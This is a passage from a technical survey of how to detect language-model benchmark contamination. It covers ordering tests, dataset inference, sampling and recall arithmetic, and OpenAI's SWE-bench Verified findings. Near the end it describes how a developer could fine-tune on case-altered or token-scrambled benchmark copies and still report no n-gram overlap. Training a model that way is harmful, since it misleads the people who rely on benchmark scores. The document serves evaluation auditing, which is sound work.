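The order of a benchmark's items offers a way to avoid needing unseen texts. A model that hasn't trained on the benchmark file should have no preference for its published order, provided that the order is arbitrary. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

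1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive items. They used 50 blocks.
2. Calculate the log-probability that the model assigns to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each block many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Calculate the difference for each block, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

difference = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

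Unlike ordinary membership inference, this test has a known false alarm rate if the order is arbitrary. It still needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by planting ten test sets in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The test missed all three that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four.

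They then tested several public models and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, with a p-value of 0.001. This result is borderline, because they ran roughly 30 tests, and at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

The ordering test can miss contamination. The Pile contains more than a tenth of the MMLU and OpenbookQA questions that *Infini-gram mini* searched for, but the test found no significant sign of either benchmark in Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on the Pile (p = 0.36 for both). The questions probably came from separate web pages, so the model couldn't learn their order in the benchmark file.

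### The Reliability Gap study

Zarzecki and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked three methods that judge a whole dataset at once:

- LLM Dataset Inference, introduced in the 2024 paper of that name, compares the suspect dataset with unseen text of the same kind. It calculates 52 membership scores for each item, uses half the items to learn which scores are informative, and runs a statistical test on the other half.
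- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates its own comparison text. A small model trained on part of the dataset writes new endings for the rest. One classifier tries to distinguish real endings from artificial ones by their text alone, and another also uses membership scores. If the second does better, the method concludes that the suspect model trained on the dataset.
- CoDeC places other items from the dataset in front of each item. This usually makes an unseen item more probable but can disrupt the recall of a memorised one. CoDeC reports the share of items that become less probable, and treats a share above 80% as strong evidence of training.

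They ran these methods on 25 models with known training data, and 201 of the 335 results were correct (60%). The table breaks down the correct results:

| Models and data | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Pythia models, parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Three OLMo 2 models, GSM8K, MMLU and DROP | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
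| Seven medical models, medical exams | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Eleven Polish models, post-training data | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

Some of these results overstate how well the methods work. On the Pile, CoDeC classed every dataset as training data, which was right half the time. For OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues count only GSM8K's training set as data the models had seen, so always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, more often than LLM Dataset Inference or CoDeC. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave that answer in all but one case.

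Each method failed for a different reason. LLM Dataset Inference works only if the suspect text and the unseen text are alike, but a benchmark's training and test sets can differ in difficulty or style. It flagged the training sets of MMLU and DROP for all three OLMo 2 models. Zarzecki and colleagues count these as six false positives, but some may be correct, because OLMo 2's mid-training data include Flan, a collection built from older benchmarks. Searching those data for the flagged questions would help determine which flags are correct. The method also missed training data, including the training set of the medical benchmark MedQA for all seven medical models.

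Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs more text than most benchmarks contain. With about 2,000 examples, its artificial endings were easy to recognise, which hid any sign of training. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each Pile subset, it was correct in 23 of 32 cases, up from 12. CoDeC could tell broad types of data apart but gave nearly the same scores to the training and test sets of one benchmark. All three methods ran with default settings, and careful tuning might improve them.

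Zarzecki and colleagues also tried two of the methods on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training set for every family except Google's Gemma 3, and the researchers infer that Gemma 3 probably didn't train on it. That inference is weak because the same method often missed training data in the medical models. Training on this set is legitimate, and a positive result wouldn't show that a model had seen the test questions.

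### How small a leak can a test detect?

A behavioural test that finds nothing may simply have had too few items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% false alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of benchmark items, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. The formula assumes the auditor has plenty of similar items known to be unseen.

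In the study by Banaei and colleagues, the best test that used no comparison model had an AUC of 0.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an e of about 0.24. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, such a test could detect a leak only if it covered at least 29% of the benchmark. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the leak would have to cover about 74%. These figures are rough because test items are shorter than most of the documents in that study and because developers may repeat the test items. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine settings where they tested it directly.

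### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had gotten models to recite solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks and had also found a clue to contamination in the benchmark's flawed tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions.

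GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that was missing from the task description. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software it was repairing, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's data and showed that material from the benchmark's projects does reach code corpora.

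About 82 of the 500 tasks have these flaws. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite or which training data contained them, so outsiders can't use its findings to correct the scores. It recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model recited a complete solution.

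Outsiders have had difficulty measuring the effect of contamination. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well models located the relevant files in benchmark tasks and in matched control tasks. The models did better on the benchmark tasks, but the differences were statistically inconclusive, and even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that training data was the cause.

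Developers could make such checks easier, without releasing a corpus, by providing token probabilities and a checkpoint from before the last training stage. Outsiders could then run the kind of collection test that needed 87 matched pairs on OLMo 2. OpenAI did not provide token probabilities or an earlier checkpoint with its account of SWE-bench Verified.

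## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing?

When a search finds nothing, the conclusion needs to state which data was searched, what rule defined a match, and what the search's recall was. *Infini-gram mini* found that none of HumanEval's 164 problems had 80% or more of its 50-character strings in DCLM-baseline. This result specifies the data and the rule, but nobody has measured the search's recall. Shortening it to "HumanEval isn't in DCLM-baseline" leaves out that the search may have missed paraphrases, reformatted copies or other versions of the problems.

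### Data the search didn't cover

Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries in OLMo 3's post-training data or in their 1% sample of its earlier training data. They first report the result with those limits, but later write that MuSR has no natural duplicates in the OLMo 3 corpus, although they had not searched 99% of the pretraining text. They also excluded long-context data and pieces of text shorter than 50 tokens, so they would have skipped a standalone copy of the baker problem.

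An auditor can also leave out a source by mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a check for shared 13-grams that skipped one source because the developers assumed they were using it only for testing, when they had also drawn training examples from it. A later check found that 175 of the 450 items in their logic test (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training data. Removing those items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the model.

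### How much a sample can miss

If an auditor searches a random share f of a corpus and recognises every copy in it, the chance of missing an item with k independent copies is:

chance of missing the item = (1 − f)^k

For a 1% sample, this is 0.99^k. The table shows how many copies an item needs for the auditor to have a good chance of finding at least one:

| Share of the corpus searched | Copies for a 50% chance | Copies for a 95% chance |
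|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 119 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

The 2.5% row corresponds to the 150-billion-token sample of Ai2's pretraining mix that Ai2 publishes. An item with five copies in the full mix has about a 12% chance of appearing in that sample.

The formula assumes that the sample includes or excludes each copy independently, but copies often occur together. Suppose a corpus contains 300 copies of the baker problem. A 1% sample of pages misses them all about 5% of the time if each is on a different page, 97% of the time if they are all on three pages of a homework site, and 99% of the time if they are all on one page. So k should count pages rather than copies. Shihab and colleagues apply the same principle to tests of model behaviour, counting a group of near-duplicates as one observation.

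Clustering matters even more if the auditor samples whole files or whole crawls. GSM8K's dirty rate rose from 0.7% in one month's crawl to 74.2% in the next, so an auditor who searched only the earlier crawl would have found almost nothing. Spiesberger and colleagues reduced this risk by sampling from every part of the corpus in proportion to its size. This keeps a large source from being left out of the sample, but a single page can still be missed.

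Finding no matches for a whole benchmark can be more informative than finding none for a single item. If each of MuSR's 250 mysteries appeared once in the pretraining data, each on a different page, a 1% sample would miss all of them only about 8% of the time. Finding none is therefore fair evidence against copies scattered widely across the web, but almost no evidence against a single file containing the whole benchmark, which the sample would miss 99% of the time.

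### How recall changes the conclusion

Even a search of the whole corpus misses some contamination. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test items are contaminated, so each item has a 30% chance of contamination before the search, and that the search produces no false positives.

With 95% recall, the search finds 285 of the contaminated items and misses 15. It leaves 715 items unflagged, so an unflagged item has about a 2% chance of being contaminated. With 6.5% recall, the search finds about 20 contaminated items and misses about 280. An unflagged item then has about a 29% chance of being contaminated, almost the same as before the search. In general, if p is the chance of contamination before the search:

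chance after a clean search = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

| Recall | Chance of contamination after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 98% | 1% |
| 95% | 2% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 6.5% | 29% |

The starting figure of 30% is invented, and a different starting estimate would give different results. In the tests by Spiesberger and colleagues, the best of the published filters removed 6.5% of confirmed semantic duplicates. That figure doesn't apply to exact copies, which the same filters find much more reliably, so an auditor needs a separate recall figure for each form of contamination.

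Sampling lowers recall too. If an item has one copy in the corpus and the auditor searches 1% of the corpus, recall can't exceed 1% even with a perfect matching rule, so finding nothing leaves the chance of contamination at about 30%.

### An audit that measured its recall

Xin measured recall in an audit of 16 collections of mathematics problems. Matching software produced 21,796 possible matches between training problems and test items. Two reviewers labelled 594 of these without seeing the software's scores. They agreed on 89.4%, and a further review settled the rest. Xin weighted the results to represent all 21,796. In the three collections set aside for testing, exact matching found 7% of the confirmed contamination, while the rule that relied mainly on an LLM judge found 98%.

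Both figures cover only the pool of matches the software proposed. A pair entered the pool only if it had an embedding similarity of at least 0.80 or shared substantial wording. A translated problem with a similarity of 0.75 could have been left out, and no reviewer would have seen it. Xin therefore doesn't present the 98% as recall for the whole corpus. If the pool contained only half of the real contamination, overall recall would be 49%, and a clean result in the illustration above would reduce the chance of contamination from 30% to 18% rather than to 1%.

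### Models that reproduce text removed from their training data

Even perfect recall under an n-gram rule wouldn't show that a model had learned nothing about a text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing text from training data and checking whether new models could still produce it:

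1. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 sequences and the largest for 175,813.
3. They removed every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the training data.
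4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left and repeated the test on the removed sequences.

The new models still completed up to about 40% of the sequences word for word. A much stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This reduced the share to about 1%, but also removed 31% of the training data. Filtering for an ordinary benchmark would remove less data, because a benchmark has far fewer items than there were sequences here.

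Liu and colleagues then searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the sequences came from templates, such as a genealogy site that publishes the same paragraph for different surnames. Changing the surname prevents a 50-token match, just as changing "sells" to "sold" prevents any 13-gram match in the baker problem. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

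*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The researchers removed 1,000 memorised sequences, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. This share was higher than in the original study, possibly because many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

The 40% and 74.4% figures are not estimates of the share of contaminated test items that an exact search misses, because both studies chose text that a model had already memorised, which probably has more near-duplicates than a typical test question. The studies also tested whether models could continue a passage, not whether they could answer a question.

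In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues taught models to reproduce texts using only altered copies. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, that the models were very unlikely to have seen. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters on 2,000 altered versions of each text. Replacing half the tokens with random ones left no long run intact, but even the smallest model learned to reproduce its target word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked well, because a tokeniser splits "THIS Is A stRing" differently from "This is a string". Cutting the text into 25-token pieces mostly failed to teach it to the models. A dishonest developer could use the successful methods to train on a benchmark and still report no n-gram overlap.

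These results undermine the usual definition of membership, under which a text is in the training data if it shares an n-gram with some document there. If n is large, near-duplicates count as absent, and if it is small, filtering removes large amounts of unrelated text. Liu and colleagues think that a different measure of similarity wouldn't fully solve the problem, because what a model learns also depends on how developers prepare and combine the data. In slides about the study, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) argues that the definition should match the consequences people care about. For a benchmark, the main consequence is a misleading score, so an auditor has to look for any text that could help a model answer an item.

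Recitation can still be useful evidence, because Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed a complex passage without training on something close to it. If a model recites a test item, its training data almost certainly contained that item or a near-duplicate.

### What an auditor can claim

The table shows what each kind of clean result supports and how an auditor could strengthen it. None of these searches can rule out influences that leave no recognisable text, such as a teacher model that has memorised the test.

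| Clean result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exact match in the full corpus | The corpus doesn't contain the item in this wording and format | The model never trained on the item | Inexact search, then a judge on the nearest matches |
| No match in a 1% sample | The item probably isn't on hundreds of separate pages | The item isn't in the corpus | Search the rest, starting with the most relevant sources |
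| No match in the pretraining data | The search found no copy in that stage | The finished model is free of contamination | Search the mid-training and post-training data |
| The judge finds no duplicate among the 100 nearest passages | The judge recognised no duplicate in the passages it read | No other passage gives the solution | Read more passages and plant paraphrases |
| No match, and the search found every planted exact copy | Exact copies are probably absent from the data searched | Paraphrases and translations are absent | Plant other forms of the item |
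| No match, and similar scores on freshly written items | Memorised items probably add little to the score | The model would do equally well on other kinds of task | Test it on a related benchmark |

### Planting copies to measure recall

An auditor can measure recall without training a model by adding test items to a copy of the corpus and counting how many the search finds. If the auditor plants 59 exact copies and the search finds them all, recall for copies of that kind is above 95% with 95% confidence. The auditor should put the copies inside ordinary pages and add them before any sampling or text extraction, so that the result includes losses from those steps.

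The planted copies should take several forms. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) tested detection methods on exact questions, paraphrases by GPT-4, other problems on similar topics, and examples that use similar reasoning. *Excess Separability* (2026) mentions that a corpus may also contain the document a question is based on, without the question itself, or later discussions of the benchmark. A search for the question's wording would miss many such documents.

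The auditor also has to check that a paraphrase is still the same problem. Shihab and colleagues had two language models check paraphrases of 200 reading-comprehension items. Only 138 passed every check, which required the paraphrase to keep the answer and limited how much wording it shared with the original. Planted copies still measure recall only for the forms the auditor thought to plant. An LLM judge may recognise a paraphrase written by a language model more easily than a student's description of an exam question on a forum.

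### Combining rules and reading the nearest matches

Using several matching rules helps only if they miss different cases. Spiesberger and colleagues combined all the published filters and standard methods they had tested, most of which compare strings, and caught 10.9% of the confirmed Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Adding another n-gram rule would probably catch few more. An embedding search with a judge can find different cases, such as translations.

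The auditor should also report how similar the nearest passages were. In the study of OLMo 3, the judge accepted 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, but almost none of the less similar pairs. If an item's nearest passage scores only 0.4, as was the case for MuSR, the text searched probably contains no close paraphrase. If many passages score above 0.8 and the judge rejects them all, the result depends much more on the judge, and a person should read some of those passages.

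### Testing the model on new items

Testing a model on newly written items helps show whether contamination that a corpus search missed has raised the model's score, which the search alone can't show. If the model solves 80% of the published items and 80% of equally difficult new ones, memorising the published items probably didn't help it much. A score 20 points lower on the new items would suggest that the search missed something, provided those items aren't harder.

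Difficulty is hard to control, even when an auditor only rewords published items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original and reworded items on models with known contamination. On HellaSwag, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items, because rewording had made them harder. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the gap for a clean version of each model. With this correction, the comparison flagged 62% to 86% of the contaminated models, depending on how they had been contaminated, and none of the clean ones. It failed on models trained on the reworded items, which scored at least as high on those items as on the originals. An auditor who suspects that the training data contains paraphrases therefore needs to test with new problems.

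Testing a model on new problems can still miss the effect of training on the test's format. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half by about as much as on the half used for training. Scores would probably rise just as much on new mysteries written in the same way, so there would be no gap between the old and new sets. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a different benchmark from the same field, on which it already scores well above chance.

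Benchmark designers can make private and published items equally difficult, apart from chance differences, by writing extra items and keeping a random selection private. Those differences can be large in a small test. With 500 items in each set and scores near 70%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a small effect. The private set also loses its value if a company stores the questions during testing and later trains on them.
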